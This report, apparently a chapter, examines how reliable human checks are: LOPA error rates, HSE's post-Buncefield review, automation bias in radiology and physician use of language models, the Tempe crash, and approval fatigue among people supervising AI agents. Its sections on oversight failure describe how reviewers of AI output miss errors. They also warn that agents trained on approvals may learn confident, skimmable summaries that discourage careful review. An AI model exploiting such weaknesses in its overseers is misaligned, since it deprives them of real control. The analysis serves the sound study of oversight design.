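The time available runs from when the reading crosses its limit, which may be some time before anyone notices, to the point where no action can prevent the accident. If operators would discover the problem only on their rounds, and the rounds are four hours apart, noticing it can take four hours. Bridges and colleagues then allow five minutes for deciding what to do in a simple plant and ten in a complex one, and add the time to carry out the response. They say the total time allowed should be at most half the time the process takes to reach the accident, and more than five minutes if the operator can stay in the control room or more than ten if the operator has to go out into the plant. Responding to a fault that nobody has seen before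 doesn't count as a layer of protection, however much time there is.

The ten-minute figure comes partly from nuclear power research in the 1980s, which suggested that control room staff would diagnose a fault correctly 90% of the time if they had ten minutes and 99% of the time if they had forty. At those rates, wrong diagnoses alone would use up the 1 in 10 failure rate allowed for an operator with only ten minutes, leaving no allowance for missing the alarm or turning the wrong valve.

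For sites that have to calculate the error rate, Bridges and colleagues offer a formula adapted from a US nuclear regulator's method. It starts from a rate of 0.0008, for someone who performs the response about every working day, and raises it for lack of practice and poor conditions. With one practice a year and otherwise ideal conditions, the rate is about 0.022. Ordinary tiredness doubles it and time pressure doubles it again, to about 0.09, just under the limit of 1 in 10. If the operator works twelve-hour shifts, tiredness multiplies the rate by five instead of two. With the same time pressure, the result is about 0.22, and the response doesn't count as a layer of protection. The multipliers are rough and rest partly on the firm's own data, but they show that a small change in working conditions can push the rate over the limit.

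Bridges and colleagues prefer drills to calculation. At three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The companies tested each of twelve responses 5 to 12 times. Average times ranged from about 2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed.

This is encouraging, but there were too few drills to establish a failure rate for any one response. An operator who fails one time in five would pass ten drills in a row about one time in nine. It takes 29 drills without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10. The 98 drills together would support a rate below about 3% if all twelve responses were equally difficult, and the companies do think similar responses can be grouped. Bridges and colleagues also recommend doubling the observed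 error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, but this has no effect when the observed rate is zero. More importantly, the operator learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills did not test whether anyone would notice it.

Much of this advice on validation was in a draft of the CCPS's 2015 guidelines but not in the published book, so it carries less authority than the conditions.

Regulators treat a 1 in 10 chance of failure more as a limit than as a starting point. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) allows no lower figure for an ordinary alarm and the person responding to it, and suggests a higher one if the operator is under time pressure. Under HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims the alarm and operator reduce risk by more than a factor of ten has to meet the engineering standard for automatic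 safety systems, and the operator counts as part of the system.

INERIS starts from a more generous figure of 1 failure in 100. Analysts then examine how the person gets the information, decides what to do and does it. A moderate difficulty at any of these stages multiplies the assumed failure rate by ten, and a serious one means the response doesn't count. For example, the rate rises to 1 in 10 if the operator has to pick the alarm out from several others, and the response no longer counts if the instructions also need some interpretation. Under the French environment ministry's own guidance, the operator running the process is normally credited with no better than 1 failure in 10.

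Bridges and colleagues write that a failure rate of about 1 in 10, or slightly lower, is near the best people achieve in diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm, and that it takes excellent working conditions. Four quick answers are weak evidence that a site has those conditions.

### What HSE found after Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. Companies with similar depots then sent the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), their analyses of how likely their tanks were to overflow. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these analyses for HSE.

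Eleven of the 15 sites relied on two layers of protection that each consisted of an alarm and an operator. The companies usually assumed the operator would fail 1 time in 10, a rate they copied from an engineering standard without evidence from the site. Many did not show that their layers were independent. The same level gauge or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer, and the operators who had to answer the alarms were often also running the transfer.

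Some of the human error figures were hard to believe. One company estimated that a tank would have less room than expected in one delivery in a million. It assumed that an outside inspector would mismeasure the tank 1 time in 1,000 and that the operator would get the level or the calculation wrong 1 time in 1,000, then multiplied the two. A second company studied the task at its own site, using an established method for estimating human error, and put the chance of miscalculating the room in a tank at 48 in 1,000, or about nine mistakes a year at 192 deliveries a year. That is nearly 50,000 times the first estimate. The first estimate requires two people to go wrong and the second only one, but that can explain the difference only if the two people's errors are almost completely unrelated.

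The second company was less careful elsewhere. It claimed that an overflow would escape detection only 2% of the time, partly because it counted gas and liquid detectors that it had not yet installed. Without them, it depended on an operator who walked round the site every two hours and would miss the first half hour of an overflow 75% of the time. The reviewers would also have removed a third company's credits for staff training and for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together reduced its estimated risk tenfold.

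Colin Chambers, who led the review, later described how HSE judges such claims. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016), he explains that a layer has to be able to "detect – think – do". Companies often claimed credit for detecting the hazard but overlooked the other two steps. An alarm doesn't count as a layer if nobody knows how to respond to it, and an operator doesn't count if the only way to stop the flow is the valve that has just jammed.

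Chambers lists three situations in which HSE refuses credit for an operator:

- The operator stops the process with a valve or switch that belongs to another layer.
- The operator depends on the sensor and display of the normal control system, which may be what failed.
- The operator has other demands on their time.

Chambers also found that companies rarely studied the operator's task before putting a number on it. Some analysts worked entirely from their desks. He worries that the effort to produce a number can distract engineers from looking for barriers against the mistakes they have identified.

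Before Buncefield, the operator at a typical depot worked out how much room the tank had, set up the pipes and valves, watched the level and stopped the flow. The safeguards against that operator's mistakes, checking the levels and responding to alarms, were also operator tasks. Afterwards, depots kept these tasks and safeguards and added a final electromechanical layer that works without the operator. HSE made fully automatic overfill protection the benchmark for large petrol tanks. *Buncefield Process Safety Report* (Ramsden, 2010) described the new standards as effectively best practice for the whole UK industry.

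The minimum reliability HSE asked of the automatic layer was only slightly better than 1 failure in 10. By that figure, the layer is barely more reliable than an operator, but it still works when the operator has made the original mistake, is busy or has misread the gauge.

### Someone who approves AI outputs

The physician who approves the model's drafts is in a worse position than an operator with an alarm, because the physician has no signal showing which draft to worry about. The default of 1 in 10 is for people who have been told that something is wrong. INERIS treats looking for a problem as a different task from responding to a signal, and gives it full credit only if people have time set aside for the search and see it as a priority. INERIS warns that someone whose rounds have never found a fault may come to think the rounds are pointless. A reviewer of a fairly accurate model could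 easily come to think the same of reviewing drafts.

The physician's check also does poorly on the four screening questions. A physician with a long queue may spend well under a minute on each draft. "Approve if appropriate" is not an explicit criterion. Correcting an order may involve the pharmacist and the nurse. A physician who approves a wrong order may never hear about it. Any one of these problems rules out the default, so the hospital would have to measure how often its physicians miss errors. Measured rates vary widely with the task and the conditions.

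The three situations in which HSE refuses credit also have close equivalents. The physician and the pharmacist may both rely on the same "hold" button to stop an order, and the button might not work. The physician may look closely only at drafts that the model has marked as uncertain, and so depend on the model to flag its own mistakes. Most physicians also approve orders between other tasks. The same-operator rule can also apply to programmers who approve an AI agent's commands. If a programmer gave the agent wrong instructions, a command that follows them faithfully will probably look right to that programmer.

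For any check by a second person, HSE asks why the checker would notice an error that the first person did not. It works through three mistakes that someone might make with a valve, and each has a counterpart among the hospital's drafts:

| Mistake with the valve | Why the checker may miss it | Similar mistake in a draft order |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens it | Opening the valve is what prompts the check | The model leaves out a drug the patient needs, so there is no order to review |
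| Somebody opens the wrong one | The checker relies on the same person or document to know which valve it should be | The physician compares the order with the wrong medication list that misled the model |
| Somebody opens it only partway | The checker sees nothing that the first person could not see | The dose is slightly too high for this patient, and the physician has only the information the model had |

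If a company can't explain why its checker would do better, HSE wants it to claim no credit for the check. HSE also points out that people may take less care over work they know someone else will check.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, have a name for reviews that exist mainly on paper. They call an arrangement "fictional human oversight" if a person is formally supervising the AI but has no practical ability to exercise independent judgement. They would test whether reviewers have five things, which in the hospital might mean:

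- *Expertise*: the physician knows that patients take this drug once a week.
- *Time*: the schedule includes a minimum number of minutes for reviewing each high-risk order.
- *Evidence*: the physician can see the original records, and not just the model's summary of them.
- *Authority*: the physician can reject or change the order without asking anyone.
- *Organisational protection*: the physician won't get into trouble for slowing things down.

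Most of these tests overlap with the LOPA conditions for plant operators, but the last one is a useful addition. An operator could meet every LOPA condition and still hesitate to shut down a plant if a colleague had been punished for doing so over a false alarm. But the five tests don't fully cover independence, since the same wrong records can mislead both the model and an expert reviewer.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the AI or refer a case to someone else, and how many deliberately planted errors they find. The planted errors are probably the most informative. If physicians approve 99% of drafts unchanged, either the model is very good or nobody is really reading the drafts. Planted errors can help distinguish these cases because, unlike the alarm cards, they test whether reviewers notice errors at all. The hospital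 would need a reliable way to withdraw the planted errors before they reached a patient. The paper is a perspective article with no new experiments, so it doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is.

LOPA gives no credit to a person who fails more than 1 time in 10. This can seem too strict for a hospital, where a physician who catches 70% of serious errors is clearly worth having, but the rule only prevents the analyst from multiplying by that physician's failure rate. The hospital can still include the physician's effect by counting the errors left in approved orders and using that number as the frequency of the initiating event.

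Suppose the model drafts 100,000 orders a year, 1 in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the physician misses 30 of those 100 errors. If all 30 involved weekly drugs ordered daily, and the dispensing software's limit on the weekly total failed 1 time in 100, about 0.3 errors a year would reach the nurse, or about one every three years. The limit would not catch a normal dose ordered for the wrong patient, so the analyst would have to leave it out of the calculation for that kind of error.

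## How often do people catch automated errors, and what changes the rate?

The physician's 70% catch rate for serious errors in that example was only an assumption. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only about 20% of mammograms correctly when an AI suggested the wrong category, and very experienced ones about 45%. Yet in some large trials, AI assistance has helped doctors find more disease. The catch rate depends partly on the person and partly on things a designer can change, such as how easy the output is to check and how often the person must give approval.

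### Why monitoring is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job often leaves people with the hardest part of it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) restate the main irony: the more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails.

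Bainbridge cited laboratory studies suggesting that even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites research showing that people detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail. This can cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose the hospital's model makes 100 serious errors a year and physicians catch 70, so 30 get through. A new model makes only 50, but the physicians have grown used to good drafts and catch only 20, so 30 still get through.

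*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or rely on the absence of a warning, despite contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of mistake that result. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when the physician approves a daily dose because the model wrote "daily". In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the pharmacist misses a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared.

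People may be no more likely to accept wrong advice from a machine than from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on physicians' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. AI advice may be more of a problem mainly because there is so much more of it.

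Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that hospitals should not rely on clinicians' vigilance to make AI safe. The article is a commentary with no new data, but the Tempe crash and several experiments support its argument.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

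According to the NTSB, the car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it switched, it stopped using her earlier positions. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. So it tracked her all the way across without predicting that she would walk into the car's path.

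The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but she got no signal that it had started. The first warning sound came 0.2 seconds before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

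The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and didn't look up until 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding. Under the guidance in the previous section, plant operators should have more than five minutes, even if they never have to leave the control room.

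The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Nothing in her record would have identified her as a poor monitor. She had had three weeks of training, had no reprimands and had earned a performance award a few months earlier.

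Uber had also removed much of what could have compensated for an inattentive operator. Five months before the crash, it cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Whenever Uber's software was driving, the car's own collision warning and emergency braking were off. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

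The Therac-25 operator in Tyler could not see the danger on the display. Uber's operator in Tempe could have seen it through the windscreen, but the design relied on the operator happening to look. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's safety systems on.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

The Tempe operator wasn't looking, but experiments with radiologists show that people also miss automated errors while looking straight at the evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to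 trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. An AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases would score 70% by itself. On these figures, the inexperienced radiologists would score about 62% with its help, and the very experienced ones about 71%.

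The table compares readings made with right and wrong advice but doesn't include unaided readings, so some of the gap could come from harder images. Sánchez adds that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. But if people miss more errors when errors are rare, radiologists using a more accurate system might catch an even smaller share of its mistakes.

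Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. On the wrongly marked scans, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only 7 times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it 19 times out of 30 either way. The study had too few readers to show that experts are immune, and the mammogram results suggest that they aren't.

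An automated system can mislead people by failing to mark a problem as much as by marking one wrongly. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This was another small study, with far more errors than readers would meet in practice. But it compared the same readers with and without the AI, so the lack of prompts is a likely cause of the drop.

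Those experiments used an AI whose reliability stayed about the same. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when a reliable system starts to fail. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and 0% for the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also showed the picture of a different recording with each sound, as another clue that the system was malfunctioning.

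Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of the wrong suggestions. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy held steady, so tiredness and harder recordings don't explain the decline. In the last three blocks, people were less accurate with the AI's help than without it.

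After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so. Participants' confidence in their own answers had dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants had doubted themselves instead of the AI. That explanation is tentative. The setting was also artificial, because the AI got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone, and a real patient would have had other symptoms that might have contradicted the AI.

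People may miss an automated error even after seeing the results of the decision. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI wrongly divided patients with a fictitious disease into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive. The treatment worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and had no effect in the second. In both experiments, doctors who saw the outcomes still judged that the treatment worked better for the "highly sensitive" patients.

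A hospital therefore can't assume that its physicians will notice when a model deteriorates. Sánchez gives a real example, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anybody evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so no individual could easily have noticed these error rates. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for such problems across many patients.

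### Physicians using language models

A language model gives a physician a written answer, often with reasons, instead of a mark on an image. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions more accurately with a model's help (82.6%) than alone (70.8%).

Other trials have found smaller gains, or none. Sánchez describes one in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians failed to benefit, though its researchers suggest poor prompting and a reluctance to give up first impressions. Physicians may also reject correct advice, so automation bias is only one way a human check can fail.

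*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials. In one, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, by Everett and colleagues (2026), physicians received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. In both cases they did better than physicians with conventional resources, but again they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

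A trial that Sánchez describes tested how physicians respond to a model's mistakes. The 44 participants had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult the model's normal suggestions, while the rest could consult suggestions that the researchers had altered to include serious errors in three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though consulting the model was optional.

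So the training didn't fully protect them, but because all 44 had taken the course, the result doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models after AI training. Both could be true, since a course might teach people to use good advice better without teaching them to recognise bad advice.

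There is also some reassuring evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before their consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, so there was no sign that physicians were simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But this tests for copying in general and doesn't measure how often physicians caught the chatbot's errors.

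### How AI can help while people miss its errors

The best evidence for AI assistance comes from medical imaging. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes in detail, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in a Swedish screening programme to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readers. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible ones, against 40.4% without it.

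*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 87 of which compared people working with AI to people working without it. The results favoured the AI-assisted group in 76 of those 87. This count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and many of the studies took place in controlled settings.

These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. Suppose doctors get 75% of cases right alone, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice, and the AI is right 90% of the time. Their accuracy with the AI is then

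0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

With the AI, the doctors' average accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, but they catch only 40% of its errors. If doctors working alone are also right 75% of the time on the cases the AI gets wrong, the AI has made them much worse at those cases. The 85% average accuracy is the right figure for deciding whether to use the AI, while the 40% catch rate is the one needed for deciding what safeguards to put after the doctor.

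Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images because its output is easy to check. A mark on a mammogram directs the radiologist to one spot, which they may be able to judge at a glance. A written diagnosis is harder to check, because doing so properly takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. None of the trials tested this hypothesis, but it also fits the finding that readers missed cancers the AI did not mark, since checking for missing marks means reading the whole image again.

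### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people tend to interpret evidence in light of an answer they have already seen, one remedy is to have them commit to their own answer first. In the hospital, the physician would write down the drug, dose and frequency before seeing the model's draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on AI.

Asking people to judge before they saw the AI's answer didn't work in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first got 52% of the final answers right, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The people who judged first had often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. With 24 people in each group, the difference could be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence against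 a large benefit.

A likely reason is that judging first keeps the AI's answer from shaping the physician's first opinion but doesn't help the physician decide whom to believe when the two disagree. A physician who thinks the AI is right 96% of the time, and knows that they are right less often, has a good reason to defer to it. The participants' mistake was to rely on a figure that was no longer true, and judging first gave them no way to discover this.

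The Everett trial is also consistent with this, since physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Judging first may still be worth the extra time because it leaves a record of every disagreement, which a hospital can study or pass to a second physician. Schlicker and colleagues also think it may help preserve diagnostic skill, though they didn't test this. But users may dislike having to judge first. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems without such safeguards.

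### Explanations and sources

Another common proposal is to have the AI explain its output so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or ways of showing the AI's uncertainty. In 38, these features made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy. In 22, some explanations added to people's mental workload or led them to rely on the AI too much. A few studies reported both effects.

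*Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. Suppose the hospital's model orders a drug daily, with the explanation "because the patient's arthritis is active". This sounds sensible but gives the physician nothing to check. If the screen instead shows the drug reference's dosing line next to the order, the physician can quickly see that the order is for a daily dose and the reference dose is weekly. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the model has answered, so they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

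Showing sources ought to be better than showing reasons, since a source is something that a reviewer can inspect. But sources can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* looked at cases where the physician and the model disagreed:

| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians adopted the model's answer when it was right | 34% | 77% |
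| Physicians kept their own answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |

A supporting source made people 43 percentage points more likely to adopt the model's right answers and 57 points less likely to resist its wrong ones. If rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one are equally bad, sources help overall only when the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements. If accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous, that threshold is higher.

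These figures may overstate the effect of the sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer, and those who already found an answer convincing may have read its source more generously. An experiment that randomly added or removed sources would settle the question. Still, the drop from 92% to 35% is a reason not to assume that citations make reviewers better at checking answers. A genuine source can support an answer that is wrong for the patient, for instance when a guideline covers a different age group.

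Mitchell and colleagues report similar shortcuts among people who use other AI tools. Some take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. These habits save time and are often reasonable, but they fail when the plan or the tests contain the error.

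### Approval fatigue

An AI agent that asks for permission before each risky step can produce hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless. Users then stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues, among others, call *approval fatigue*. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which sell agents, have identified it as a central weakness of this kind of oversight.

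*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, who told *The Register* that "Human-in-the-loop isn't necessarily the gold standard." Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and quite soon a poor one. He compared them to emergency-room staff, who react to every alarm on their first day but eventually stop because most are false.

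Under Amazon's alternative, a named person remains responsible for whatever their agent does, and the agent has narrow permissions, automatic safeguards and complete logs. Brandwine gave no measurements, and as Hembree notes, Amazon sells agent services that would be easier to expand without human approvals. The description of fatigue is still plausible. But responsibility doesn't replace a check, because knowing whose agent deleted a database doesn't restore the data. Most of the protection in Amazon's scheme would therefore have to come from the permissions and automatic safeguards.

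*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. It compares a reviewer who reads each of five requests carefully with one who gets hundreds and approves a malicious action somewhere after the three-hundredth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system sends its reviewer only 60% of harmful actions and the reviewer stops 90% of those, or 54% of all harmful actions. A second system sends every harmful action to its reviewer, who is tired and stops only 40% of them. The first system is safer, even though 40% of its harmful actions never reach a person.

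If the reviewer were slightly less tired and stopped 60%, the second system would do better. The argument depends on how fast the catch rate falls as requests increase, which each workplace would have to measure for its own reviewers. It also depends on choosing the right requests to drop. Uber's engineers had good reason to worry about false alarms, but their solution left the operator with no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

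Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to cut the number of requests without leaving people uninformed. An organisation can define in advance what an agent may do without asking. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once, so the reviewer sees how they fit together. Software can check whatever doesn't need human judgement. These proposals are sensible and draw on earlier research into attention and interface design, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test them.

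Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because users who hand work to an agent get less practice at that work, understand less of what the agent is doing and become worse at judging it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent, approvals from tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

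Much of the evidence that people get worse at supervising agents comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a language model. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in agents' work and tracking the same supervisors' catch rates over several months. It would also help to study supervising an agent separately from using one. In most of the cases that Mitchell and colleagues discuss, one person does both and wants the agent to finish. A reviewer who still does the same work by hand and gains nothing from a quick approval may not get worse in the same way.

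Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way people adapted to search engines may not carry over to agents, because a search engine only returns results for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. However, Anthropic's usage data, cited in the Singapore Consensus, provide some evidence of adaptation. Experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupted them more often. They seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This might be a better use of limited attention, but the data don't show whether these users catch more errors, and people are known to be bad at watching for something to go wrong.

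### Time, rotation and practice

A physician with twenty seconds per case can't check much, but the evidence that giving reviewers more time helps is indirect. In the trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but also took longer, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thinking time. In the heart-sound experiment, participants could replay each recording as often as they wanted but still accepted many wrong suggestions. More time probably helps only if the reviewer has something further to look at, such as the patient's original chart.

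Review times may be more useful as a warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers get faster while approving the same share of cases, or spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. Either could mean attention is slipping. But reviewers also get faster as their skills improve, and those who know that managers are timing them can leave the screen open to appear slower. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that its measures can become targets.

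They also recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks. These measures are sensible because people tire, but they report no trial showing that rotation raises the catch rate for AI errors. The measures would not help much with automation bias, because a well-rested physician has the same reasons to believe the AI as a tired one. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could take a break halfway through, and their unaided judgement never declined, but the AI's wrong answers still misled them.

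Another remedy is to add a second operator. NTSB describes Uber's second operator as someone who could have spotted the hazard and whose presence reminded the driver of her responsibilities. Removing that person meant the remaining operator had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. NTSB didn't measure how much difference a second operator makes, and two people watching the same reliable system may both become complacent.

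Mitchell and colleagues want people to work regularly without AI so that they don't lose their skills. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured such a loss. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres began using AI routinely. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change might explain part of the fall, and three months is too short to show whether it lasted.

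The result also weakens the case for scheduling unaided sessions as a remedy. In the three months after AI was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of the study's examinations without it, an average of 34 each, and their detection rate seems to have fallen despite this regular practice. Perhaps they had become used to waiting for the software to mark something, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability. If so, unaided sessions would not guarantee that staff stay good at the work, and a hospital would need to check how well they perform without AI.

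## How much protection does a second check add?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a researcher who notices 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant that notices 60%. If they miss hazards independently of each other, both will miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%, of the hazards. The researcher alone would miss 20%, so even a mediocre assistant would catch more than half of the hazards that the researcher misses.

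Radpour was responding to a benchmark whose makers judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour's objection is fair, since a tool can be useful well below that threshold if a competent person is also looking. But multiplying the two miss rates assumes the misses are independent. Radpour argues that they largely are when the AI only advises or audits, because a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. Radpour doesn't measure this, and tiredness is only one reason for missing a hazard. Some hazards are hard for anyone to see, and a researcher who trusts the AI may stop looking.

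### What correlation does to the sum

A common measure of how far two checks' misses coincide is φ (phi), the correlation between two yes-or-no results. It is 1 if the checks miss exactly the same errors and 0 if one check's misses say nothing about the other's. It is negative if each check tends to catch what the other misses. If one check misses a share p of the errors and the other misses a share q, the share that both miss is

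p × q + φ × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q)).

For Radpour's researcher and assistant, this is

0.08 + φ × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.08 + 0.196φ.

With φ at 0.41, the researcher and the assistant both miss about 16% of the hazards, twice the original estimate. The researcher alone misses 20%, so the assistant catches only a fifth of the hazards the researcher misses, instead of three fifths. With φ at 0.60, both miss 19.8%, so the assistant adds almost no protection.

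Both values of φ come from an experiment, described below, in which people and AI models judged questions related to AI safety. The first is for people paired with a model and the second is for two models. Nobody has shown that either value applies to laboratory hazards, and the possible range of φ depends on the two miss rates. The calculation still shows that a second check can lose nearly all its benefit while the accuracy of both checks stays the same.

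### The nuclear industry's equations

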